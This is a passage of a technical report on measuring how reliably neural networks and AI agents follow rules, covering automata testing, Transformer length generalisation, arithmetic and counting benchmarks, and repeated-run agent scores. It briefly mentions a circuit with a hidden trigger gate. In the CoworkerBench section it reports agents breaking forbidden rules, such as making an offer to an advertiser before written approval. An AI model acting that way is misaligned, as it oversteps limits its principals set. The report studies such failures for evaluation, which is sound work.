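Here $C$ is a set of strings that lead to every state of the correct machine. $\Sigma^{\le k+1}$ contains all strings of up to $k+1$ symbols, where $k$ is the maximum number of extra states the tested machine might have. $W$ is a set of endings that distinguish any two states of the correct machine. A machine that passes all these tests and has at most $k$ more states than the correct one gives the right answer on every string of any length.

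For the comparison machine, $C$ can consist of the empty string and the digit pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $W$ can consist of the empty string and (0, 1). The ending (0, 1) separates "equal so far" from "$a$ is larger" because it changes the answer to "no" only if the numbers were equal up to that point. With $k = 0$, these sets give 23 different tests, none with more than three digits per number.

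These 23 tests are enough. The tests that join a string in $C$ directly to an ending in $W$ show that the machine has three states that behave differently. By assumption it has no others, so each corresponds to a state of the correct machine. The tests with a symbol in the middle then check that every symbol leads from each state to the right next state. The faulty "strictly larger" rule fails the test that compares 0 with 0.

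The number of tests depends heavily on the assumed limit on extra states. Allowing one extra state raises it to 93, five to about 24,000, and ten to about 24 million. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, point out that no finite set of tests is enough without some such assumption, because if the longest test has $N$ symbols, a machine can behave correctly for the first $N$ symbols and go wrong afterwards. They also consider a small limit unrealistic in practice, since one additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) describes the limit as hard to estimate.

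Vaandrager and Melse propose a different assumption, which allows many more states: any state of the tested machine is at most $k$ symbols away from one that the strings in $C$ reach. One of their examples is a model of the software that handles internet connections in the FreeBSD operating system. The model has 55 states and 13 possible inputs, and with $k = 2$ the assumption covers machines with up to 9,309 states. They prove that the W-method and several related methods already detect every fault under this broader assumption, so the stronger guarantee requires no extra tests.

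Such an assumption is still hard to justify for a neural network. A network that carries forward only 100 numbers of 16 bits each can have up to $2^{1600}$ states. A useful guarantee therefore has to rest on more specific facts about how the network computes.

### Transformers and longer inputs

Researchers have looked for an input length such that any two Transformers in a given class that agree on every input up to that length must also agree on every longer one. A tester could then certify a model by checking every input up to that length. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, ask when such a length can be calculated in advance. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, give the first numerical bounds on the training length needed, for models with one or two layers. In their proofs, a model generalises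 to longer inputs once shorter inputs can reproduce its internal behaviour on the longer ones.

The answer depends on the precision of the model's arithmetic. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient test length for Transformers whose attention has a precision that grows with the input. If the precision is fixed throughout, a sufficient length exists and grows at most exponentially with the model's size and precision.

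In the worst case, tests do have to be that long. Yang and colleagues describe a one-layer Transformer with $p$ bits of precision that accepts a string only if it contains at least $2^p$ copies of the letter a. Any test that distinguishes it from a model that rejects everything must have at least $2^p$ letters. For 16 bits that is 65,536 letters, and for 32 bits it is about 4.3 billion.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, derive an explicit length for fixed-precision Transformers whose only information about position is the order in which they read the symbols. They imagine a machine that follows two models side by side and enters a permanent "disagreement" state as soon as their outputs differ. For these Transformers, the machine can stay in a state for several symbols, but it never returns to a state it has left.

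Now suppose that some very long string leads to disagreement. Delete every symbol that left the machine where it was. The shortened string still leads to disagreement, and it is no longer than the longest possible chain of different states. If the models agree on all strings up to that length, they must therefore agree on every string. One of the two upper bounds that Henry and colleagues give for this length is

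$$\binom{rL + |\Sigma|}{|\Sigma|},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers in the trained model, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different symbols and $r$ is a constant that depends on the number format.

This is an exact guarantee, but it requires agreement on all strings up to the bound, and their number grows exponentially with length. Henry and colleagues also prove a version for random strings, which again bounds only average-case error. If two models disagree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of random strings up to a sufficient length, they disagree on less than $3\varepsilon$ of random strings up to any greater length.

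The theory also predicts that a few long training examples can be more useful than many short ones. With two symbols and a critical length of 20, doubling the training length from 20 to 40 reduces the number of examples the guarantee requires by a factor of more than 500,000. Short random strings rarely pass through the whole chain of states, so few of them provide information about how the model behaves on long inputs. In experiments with ordinary training on three kinds of task, longer examples greatly reduced the number needed for accuracy on strings five times as long as those in training.

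The bounds are not yet realistic for any actual model, because their constants depend on how many values the number format can represent. In practice, generalisation to longer inputs is usually partial. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which Transformers generalised from training lengths of 50 to test lengths of 150, or from 40 to 500, but note that performance always declines at some greater length.

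### Choosing tests to find failures

When no practical certificate exists, a tester can still search for inputs that are likely to expose a fault, which is called falsification. One confirmed failure refutes the claim that the model follows the rule, but a search that finds none is evidence only against faults it could have found.

The simplest approach is to test inputs at and near the boundaries in the specification. For the comparison rule, these include (7, 7), (7, 8) and (8, 7), as well as zero and the largest permitted number. For the refund rule, they include requests for exactly the limit and for one cent more. Boundary tests expose the "strictly larger" model immediately. They are less useful for finding a fault like the extra gate's, which is unrelated to any boundary in the specification.

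Property-based testing automates more of the work. The tester writes down a property that must hold for all inputs, and a program generates inputs and looks for a violation. For example, for any two numbers, the model should answer "yes" to at least one of the pairs $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$. The "strictly larger" model breaks this property whenever the numbers are equal. How quickly the test finds a violation depends on the generator. A uniform generator produces equal numbers once in 4.3 billion attempts on average, while one that copies the first number into the second a tenth of the time does so about once in ten.

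Metamorphic testing compares a model's answers to related inputs, so it can work even when nobody knows the correct answer. For example, adding 1 to both numbers should not change the result of a comparison. However, the "strictly larger" model passes every such test, because the addition never changes which number is strictly larger. Similarly, a customer-service agent may treat all wordings of a refund request alike and still apply the wrong limit to every one.

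In optimisation-based falsification, a program scores how close the model comes to breaking its specification, then changes the input to bring it closer. If the comparison model's confidence grows with the gap between the two numbers, a search for its least confident answers moves towards smaller gaps and soon reaches equal pairs. For the circuits with an extra gate, the final gate's score is identical to the correct circuit's on every input except the trigger, so a search that uses only that score gets no such guidance. A search with access to the extra gate's weighted sum could find the trigger easily, because each correct digit raises the sum by one.

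### The Neural GPU's long carries

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) introduced the Neural GPU, a neural network designed to learn algorithms, in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*. It repeatedly applies the same small set of operations to its input, with more repetitions for longer inputs. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained it to add 20-digit numbers and tested it on much longer ones. It got every digit right in more than 99% of random 100-digit additions.

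The models were much less reliable when a carry had to travel through many digits, as in 999,999 + 1, where it passes through all six nines. With random binary numbers, the probability that a carry travels $k$ places is about $2^{-k}$, so random tests almost never include carries much longer than 20 places, and the models typically failed on those. Long carries are even rarer with decimal numbers, and most models became unreliable when the carry was longer than about six digits.

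When Price and colleagues added long carries to the training data, which had only 20-digit numbers, the resulting models usually handled carries of 20 places but not of 30. They also trained 1,121 copies of the decimal model from different random starting points and measured the carry length at which each copy began to fail more than half the time. This length was 7 to 9 digits for 94% of the copies, at least 33 for 5.5%, and 112 for the best copy. Random tests would hardly separate these models, because fewer than one in a million random 100-digit sums contain a carry of ten or more digits.

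A simple metamorphic test exposed a similar weakness in multiplication. Adding leading zeros to a number does not change its value, but a model with an error rate below 1% on random 100-digit numbers could multiply 2 by 2 correctly and then fail when each 2 had 99 leading zeros. One model failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits written this way. Different copies of the model failed on different pairs, so averaging several of them removed these errors. Averaging did not help with long carries, on which all the copies failed.

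These results show how much the choice of tests can matter. Knowing how addition works was enough to suggest testing long carries, and a few such tests revealed a fault that random testing had missed. The results are ten years old and come from a small, specialised network, so they are not evidence about arithmetic in current models.

### Asking for counterexamples

Angluin's L\* algorithm learns from counterexamples, which it gets through equivalence queries that check a proposed automaton against the target. When the learner can only run the target machine, it has to search for counterexamples by testing. Kocsis and colleagues note that testers commonly use the W-method for this, treating the proposed automaton as the specification and the unknown machine as the implementation under test. The method requires a limit on how many more states the unknown machine can have than the proposed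 automaton. If that limit is correct, passing the tests proves that the two are equivalent.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L\* to find an automaton that describes what a trained recurrent neural network does. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. They answered membership queries by running the network. For equivalence queries, they built a second, simplified automaton by grouping similar internal states of the network, and compared it with the one L\* proposed.

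When the two automata disagreed about an input, the researchers ran the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, they gave L\* the input as a counterexample. If the simplified automaton was wrong, they divided its groups of states more finely and compared the automata again. This method can find counterexamples much faster than random sampling when the proposed automaton is nearly right.

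The method also showed that some networks had reached 100% accuracy on both their training and test data without learning the intended rule. For example, the search found that a network trained to recognise simple email addresses wrongly accepted "25.net", which appeared in neither set.

Weiss and colleagues stopped some searches after a time limit or when the automaton became too large. Even complete agreement between the two automata did not prove that either matched the network, because both could be wrong about the same input. The comparison would then never lead the researchers to test that input.

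## How reliably do current models apply simple rules?

The Neural GPU was a small network that did only arithmetic. Researchers have since tested general-purpose language models on addition, multiplication, counting and other tasks whose rules are fully known. On one benchmark of short problems, the best models of late 2026 followed such rules almost without error when they had time to reason. Models from a year earlier failed on surprisingly small problems. Studies of those failures help explain what causes rule errors and what an accuracy score leaves out.

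### The models of late 2026

In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al.) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 elementary tasks, such as reversing a string, sorting a list, obeying a formatting instruction and counting the objects in a picture. The tasks come in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants. The variants change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image, but not the logic of the task. Each model answered every prompt six times, without tools.

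The main score, a family version of pass^4, estimates the probability that a model gets 16 answers right in a row, four to each of the four prompts. The last two columns below give this score for the 40 families of mathematical and algorithmic tasks, which are the closest to rule-like capabilities. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering.

| Model | Single answers correct | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, mathematical and algorithmic | The same at low effort |
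|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 98.3% comes from one wrong answer out of 960. When a model answers a prompt correctly on five of six runs, there is a one-in-three chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all correct. The family containing that prompt therefore scores one third, the other 39 families score 1, and the average is 98.3%. At low effort, the same model's average reasoning across the whole benchmark fell from 204 tokens per task to 14, and its score on these families fell to 57.2%. A reliability figure therefore applies to a model at a particular setting.

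These models are much more reliable than those of a few months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, got all 16 answers right in 54.2% of families, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The error rates are probably higher than on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of a panel of older models had got wrong. They also required that at least three out of four people had solved each family's original prompt. People working with pen and paper got 90.8% of those original prompts right.

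GPT-6.2 Astra resembles the patchy model described earlier more than the noisy one. If its errors, which made up 2.2% of its answers, had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families. It did much better because most of its errors were on about eleven prompts that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score comes from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest comes from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

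A model that can solve one version of a task may still fail another. Each of the top 12 models made errors on only one of the four prompts in 61% to 85% of the task families where it made any error. Different models often failed the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. The researchers had checked that this prompt was unambiguous and followed the same logic as the others.

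Some of these errors were not failures to apply a rule. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting overlapping objects. In another 8%, the model missed a changed detail in a familiar question, such as a well-known riddle, and answered the familiar version instead. Some smaller models worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different answer.

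### How far a model gets without an error

A tester who reports accuracy has to choose which problems to include, and for tasks like multiplication the choice of sizes can determine the score. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes reporting instead how far a model gets before its first error. The zero-error horizon is

$$\max\{\,n : \text{the model correctly answers every problem of size at most } n\,\}.$$

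The definition applies to a fixed model and prompt, and assumes that the model always picks the most likely next token. For multiplication, Sato defines size as the larger of the two numbers.

In January 2026 Sato measured the horizon of GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model, without giving it tools. In the multiplication prompt, Sato told it to answer with only the integer.

| Task | Zero-error horizon | Problems up to that size | An error at the next size |
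|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two numbers | 126 | 15,876 | 127 × 82: answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 |
| Is the number of 1s in a binary string even or odd? | 4 digits | 30 | 11000: answered "odd" |
| Are the parentheses in a string balanced? | 10 characters | 2,046 | Called an 11-character string balanced |

The last error is striking because a string with an odd number of parentheses can never be balanced. GPT-5.2 often made a similar mistake in OpenAI's web interface even when it reasoned before answering. These results are specific to GPT-5.2 and don't show what later models can do.

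Sato also compared the horizon with accuracy for Qwen2.5, an older family of models with published weights. The accuracy figures cover all 9,801 products of numbers from 1 to 99. The last column shows how much the horizon varied across five wordings of the prompt.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Horizon with the standard prompt | Horizons with five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 20 | 10–20 |
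| 3 billion | 79.3% | 15 | 9–15 |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 22 | 21–22 |
| 14 billion | 97.1% | 26 | 26–43 |
| 32 billion | 98.6% | 33 | 33–46 |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 42 | 40–45 |

The two largest models made almost the same number of errors, 140 and 141, but the larger one made its first error later. The 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models both got every product up to 20 × 20 right, so a tester who stopped there would have found no difference between them.

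The horizon has the opposite weakness because it depends on a single error. A model with a horizon of 100 drops to 9 if a small change makes it fail one product involving the number 10. Changing the prompt can also reverse the ranking of two models. When the prompt told the models to act as a calculator, the 32-billion-parameter model reached a horizon of 46 and the 72-billion-parameter model reached 40. Sato recommends measuring with several prompts and using the lowest result in safety-critical work.

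Within its range, the horizon is an exact certification, like the full test of 8-bit comparisons. The 72-billion-parameter model answered all 1,764 products up to 42 × 42 correctly, but this result covers only that prompt, and the model might still get one of these products wrong in the middle of a longer calculation. Beyond the horizon, the measure shows only that at least one error exists, though the accuracy score shows that errors are still uncommon up to 99.

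The guarantee also depends on the model being deterministic. If its answers vary and it gets some product wrong on one run in ten, a single pass through the problems misses that fault 90% of the time. Repeating the tests helps, but a few repeats establish little. Suppose that a tester asks a model seven multiplications five times each and all 35 answers are right. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the average failure rate on those seven problems could still be as high as

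$$1 - 0.05^{1/35} \approx 8.2\%$$

at 95% confidence. For any single one of the seven, five clean runs allow a failure rate of up to 45%. The result gives no limit at all for an eighth multiplication that the tester did not ask. If the tester had drawn the seven at random from a larger set, the result would say something about that set, but not much. A patchy model gives the same answer on every repeat, so the 35 runs would count as only seven tests, and the limit would be about 35%.

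### Adding long numbers

Testing every addition problem soon becomes impossible as the numbers get longer, because there are about $8 \times 10^{35}$ pairs of 18-digit numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) therefore drew 100 random pairs of numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tested six models from 2025 or earlier without tools: GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, and Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google.

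All six models became clearly less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made some errors at 20 digits. The grading was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if any number in it matched the sum. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so it sometimes handled longer numbers better than shorter ones.

Two kinds of mistake account for 56% to 92% of errors, depending on the model. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, it might add 5,555,550 and 123,456. Bie and colleagues counted an error as misalignment if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum. A random wrong answer would match only about 0.002% of the time.

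These errors seem to be related to how models divide numbers into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, and it made more mistakes when one or two digits were left over at the end. The most common shift was three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appear to group digits in the same way, and one place for the Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read each digit separately. Uneven groups cannot be the whole explanation, because the models that read single digits tended to make more misalignment errors overall.

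The other kind is a close carry error. In long addition, a column that adds up to 10 or more passes a 1 to the column on its left. The models often went wrong in borderline cases, carrying when a column added up to exactly 9 or failing to carry when it added up to exactly 10. For example, a model that wrongly carries from the last column of 10 + 19 answers 39 instead of 29. Models write their answers from left to right, so they have to choose each digit before writing the digits to its right, which determine whether there is a carry. Bie and colleagues cite earlier work on smaller models that attributes such errors to difficulty anticipating carries.

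These errors seem to compound like independent failures in a long task, where each borderline column is one step. About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a 75-digit sum typically has 15. A model that handles each one correctly 99% of the time would get 86% of those sums right.

To test this, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 borderline columns and counted how many of those columns each model got right before its first mistake. The counts often came close to the prediction, especially for Gemma, though several models made fewer mistakes than predicted on the last borderline column. A model that has learned the carrying rule but sometimes fails to apply it can make errors of this type. The researchers did not analyse repeated attempts at the same sum, so the result does not show whether a second attempt would fail in the same column.

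### Counting identical items

Counting requires an even simpler rule, adding one for each item. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) introduced a measure called stable counting capacity. Dai and Fan gave 126 model variants sequences such as "a, a, a" and asked how many times the letter occurred. At each stage they tried 16 random lengths around a central value and called the model stable if its average error was below 5% of that value. A model can meet this standard without giving a single correct answer. For example, if it is always one short at lengths around 100, its average error is only 1%.

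*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), a later version, requires exact answers. It reports 296 measurements of 205 models, some of them tested both with and without reasoning. The models had no tools and had to reply with a single integer. Each model answered one question at each length, starting from one item. A model's counting capacity is the length that best divides its results into a part with more than half the answers right and a part with fewer than half right.

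In every measurement that reached a clear limit, the model's capacity was far below the length of text it can accept. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy usually fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth of the capacity. The models tested include Claude Fable 5, with a capacity of 317, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with about 95, but not GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models did not always do better. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 622 items, but Claude Opus 5 reached only 132.

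A model can make errors at lengths below its counting capacity, so capacity is not a zero-error horizon. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model gave correct answers at some lengths beyond its first error, so the first error was usually an isolated slip. Claude Fable 5 made a few such slips before it reached 317. A developer who needs every count to be right therefore cannot rely on a model at every length up to its capacity.

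Capacity also depends on how the items are formatted. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 formats and found that the choice of model affected capacity much more than the format did. Repeated measurements of one model usually agree closely, but an individual measurement can differ from the others by 20–30%.

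Individual answers are less repeatable. Dai and Fan tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times near its limit, with its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. All five runs gave the same result, right or wrong, at only 83% of the lengths they all covered. A model run on a company's servers may therefore give different answers even at a setting that should make it deterministic, so a zero-error horizon measured in one run may not hold in the next.

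### Where the count gets lost

Turning on reasoning did not generally help models count. Across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Yet some of the same models could follow other long procedures. Claude Sonnet 5, with a counting capacity of 89, followed chains of about 300 links in which each word pointed to another. GPT-5.6 Terra, with a capacity of 115, worked through 320 steps of a four-state automaton with 97% accuracy.

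Dai and Fan suggest that the difference is whether a model can use written notes. A model following a chain of words can write down the current word and find it again in the text. When it counts identical items, it can write "40 so far", but nothing in the text marks which item was the fortieth.

The errors also suggest that models lose part of the count and keep the rest. When Gemini 3.7 Flash went past its limit, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. When asked for only the last digit, it was right on 233 of 240 tests, at lengths up to 479. The same error of 100 appeared when it wrote its answer in words, so the error doesn't come from writing out the final digits, though it could still arise in the earlier reasoning.

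Dai and Fan looked for the count in the activations of six models with published weights. Below each model's limit, a linear formula could recover the count from the activations at every depth they tested. Past the limit, the value recovered from the early layers still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the value from the last layer fell as the true count rose. Some information about the count therefore remains in the early layers but does not reach the answer in a usable form.

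Dai and Fan then tested whether the models use this internal information. They copied the activations for the last eight to twelve items of one sequence into another sequence of a different length. If the activations carry the count, the model should continue from the first sequence's total. gpt-oss-20b did so exactly in 10 of 13 cases, and two other models did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18. This is good evidence that these activations affect the count, but it does not explain why the count fails at a particular length.

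Sato's multiplication data suggest, though only indirectly, that small models' errors come from gaps in memory and large models' errors from mistakes in carrying out a procedure. The smallest Qwen2.5 models did better on products that appear more often in a large collection of web text, which suggests that they had partly memorised the answers. This link almost disappeared in the largest models, whose errors instead resembled slips in long multiplication. Of the 72-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, 90% were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100. The 32-billion-parameter model made the same kind of error when it gave 34 × 29 as 1,006 instead of 986.

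### Answers with code tools

All the results so far are for unaided models. A model that can run code has a much easier task, because it only has to write a short program and report the output. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it was far more accurate on long sums than any of the unaided models. It still made some errors, either because it did not use the tool or miscopied the tool's answer.

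Sato points out that a model with a calculator could in principle have an infinite zero-error horizon for multiplication. In practice, it may not use the calculator for a small product and may get the answer wrong. A test of the combined system therefore needs to include easy problems as well as hard ones.

Models can also make mistakes when copying the input. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a sequence of identical items into a tool call, both were accurate up to a few hundred items and then began to make mistakes. Even a correct counting program returns the wrong total if the model gives it the wrong number of items. Software can avoid this by passing the original text directly to the program.

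## How should an agent's rule-following be measured over repeated runs?

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools, such as an email account or a customer database. Its actions take effect as it works, and a user usually gives it each task only once. The same agent can complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, so running each task once is a poor way to measure how reliably the agent follows a rule.

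### Why the same agent passes and fails

Agents usually sample their text randomly, and one different word early in a task can change which file the agent opens next. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, as in the counting tests. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) attribute it to causes such as rounding differences and changes in the load on a company's servers. In many tests another language model plays the customer, and its wording varies too.

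*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed attempts by 22 models at 108 tool-use tasks, with three runs for each combination of model and task. Of the 2,286 combinations, 12.5% succeeded every time, 65% failed every time and 22.5% had mixed results. Of the combinations that succeeded at least once, 64% also failed at least once.

Lee then compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most successful runs by other model families had used. Successful runs stayed closer to this list than failed ones, but the difference was undetectable in the first half of a run and clear only towards the end. After one unusual tool call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Lee concludes that gradual drift causes many failures. Drift may also be partly a symptom, since an agent that has misread a file may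 start trying other tools. Either way, drift could serve as a warning sign, and Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had drifted furthest by the three-quarter point would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

### Three ways to score repeated runs

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent completes task $i$ on a single run. If runs are independent and the test has $N$ tasks, the three usual scores are

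$$\text{pass@}1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^k.$$

The metric pass@1 measures success on one run, pass@k measures success on at least one of $k$ runs, and pass^k measures success on all $k$ runs. pass@k suits tasks such as writing code, where automatic tests can pick a working program out of several attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k because customers need the agent to handle their requests correctly every time.

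Two agents with the same average can have very different scores:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed and one never does | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The 43% is $0.9^8$, because success probabilities multiply over repeated runs as they do over the steps of a long task. For a given pass@1, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same success rate, and it can never exceed pass@1.

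These agents correspond to the noisy and patchy models described earlier. Retrying helps the noisy agent if something can recognise a successful attempt, but it doesn't help the patchy one. The patchy agent's failures are easier to manage, because a developer can find the tasks it always fails and give them to a person. But its pass^k stays at 90% for any $k$, even though its worst-case error is 100%, because pass^k is still an average over the tasks in the test.

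An agent's failures can be concentrated in a few tasks or spread across many. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's Astra at low effort five times on each of 50 computer tasks. It succeeded on all five runs for 42 tasks, on four runs for two tasks and on none for six. Its pass^5 was therefore 84%, only slightly below its pass@1 of 87.2%. If its success rate had been the same on every task, its pass^5 would have been about 50%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each and found much more variation between runs. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% on all 20 runs. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20, so at least three of the four models with a higher pass@1 had a lower pass^20.

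Estimating these scores takes some care. If an agent succeeds on $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, an unbiased estimate of that task's contribution to pass^k is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs and $k=3$, this gives 40%. Simply cubing the observed 80% gives 51%, and this shortcut is too optimistic on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k gives estimates that are too low. The difference can matter in published results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses the shortcut and reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2, but the model completed only 44 of the 507 tasks on all 20 runs, or 8.7%.

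Many benchmarks use only three runs, and an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on a task has an 86% chance of completing it on all three.

### Four dimensions of reliability

An agent can complete a task every time and still be unreliable in other ways, such as failing when a customer rewords the request. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

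| Dimension | How Rabanser and colleagues measured it | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: do repeated runs turn out the same? | Outcomes, actions and costs over five runs | Little improvement |
| Robustness: does success survive changed conditions? | Reworded requests, tool failures, changed data formats | Most cope well with tool failures and new formats; many still fail on reworded requests |
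| Predictability: does the agent know when it is likely to fail? | The agent's confidence in its own result | Confidence matches average success better; telling successes from failures improved on only one benchmark |
| Safety: how often does it break a rule, and how badly? | A language model looks for violations in the record of each run | Markedly fewer violations |

For a task with success rate $p$, their score for consistent outcomes is $(2p-1)^2$. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the earlier example, the noisy agent scores 0.64 and the patchy one scores 1. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, because the aim is to measure consistency separately from accuracy.

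The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Over 24 months of releases, it rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. The study's newest models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study doesn't show whether this slow trend continued into late 2026. Consistency has since improved sharply on the short problems of *Humanity's First Exam*.

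Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy while agents remain imperfect, because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in ways that call for different precautions. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is also always consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy.

The researchers kept safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. They define the safety score as

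$$1 - \Pr(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}],$$

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. So does an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks, though few businesses would regard the two as equally safe. Averaging this 0.99 with three other scores would make the violations even harder to see. The researchers therefore report the frequency and severity of violations separately as well, and treat any decline in safety as a failure to meet a hard constraint.

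### Working among colleagues

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) places agents in simulated organisations for a working day. Its 100 tasks involve everyday work in 60 occupations, with language models playing the colleagues. A run passes only if the agent meets every check for its task. Of the 566 checks across all tasks, 162 forbid something, such as revealing a confidence or taking a decision that belongs to someone else.

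| Model and effort | One run | At least once in three | All three | "Must do" checks failed | "Must not" checks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 5.5% | 14.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% | 6.9% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 6.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% | 6.7% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% | 9.4% | 20.0% |
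| Kimi K3.1, max | 18.2% | 27.3% | 8.1% | 22.2% | 35.4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's three-run results cover only the 94 tasks that were graded in all three runs. The model completed 47 of these every time, 32 some of the time and 15 never. Its pass^3, the share of tasks completed in all three runs, is therefore 50%. The 95% interval is wide, from 40% to 60%, because there are so few tasks.

In one task, the agent manages a television schedule, and a network broadcast displaces a show that an advertiser has paid for. The agent may not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra passed every check on one of three runs. On the other two it made the offer too early, and on one of these it tried to withdraw the offer after the email had reached the advertiser.

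In 16 of the 32 tasks that GPT-6.2 Astra completed inconsistently, a failing run did something that the task forbade. All 32 count as solved under pass@3. Outside a test, a second attempt may come too late, because the agent may already have made a promise or revealed a secret during the first.

The tasks are harder than a random sample of office work because Barres and colleagues kept only those that at least one of four models had failed. Professionals who tried some of the tasks without an AI assistant passed every check on only 6.2% of workdays, but they were new to the company and the clock ran eight times too fast. However, the language model that graded the runs was sometimes too lenient, so the agents' pass rates may be too high.

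### When tools fail

The agent's tools work normally in *CoworkerBench*, but *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made tools fail on purpose. It gave agents tasks involving services such as email, calendars and customer records. Each call to a service had a fixed probability of failing, either by returning an error or responding slowly. A run passed if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1.

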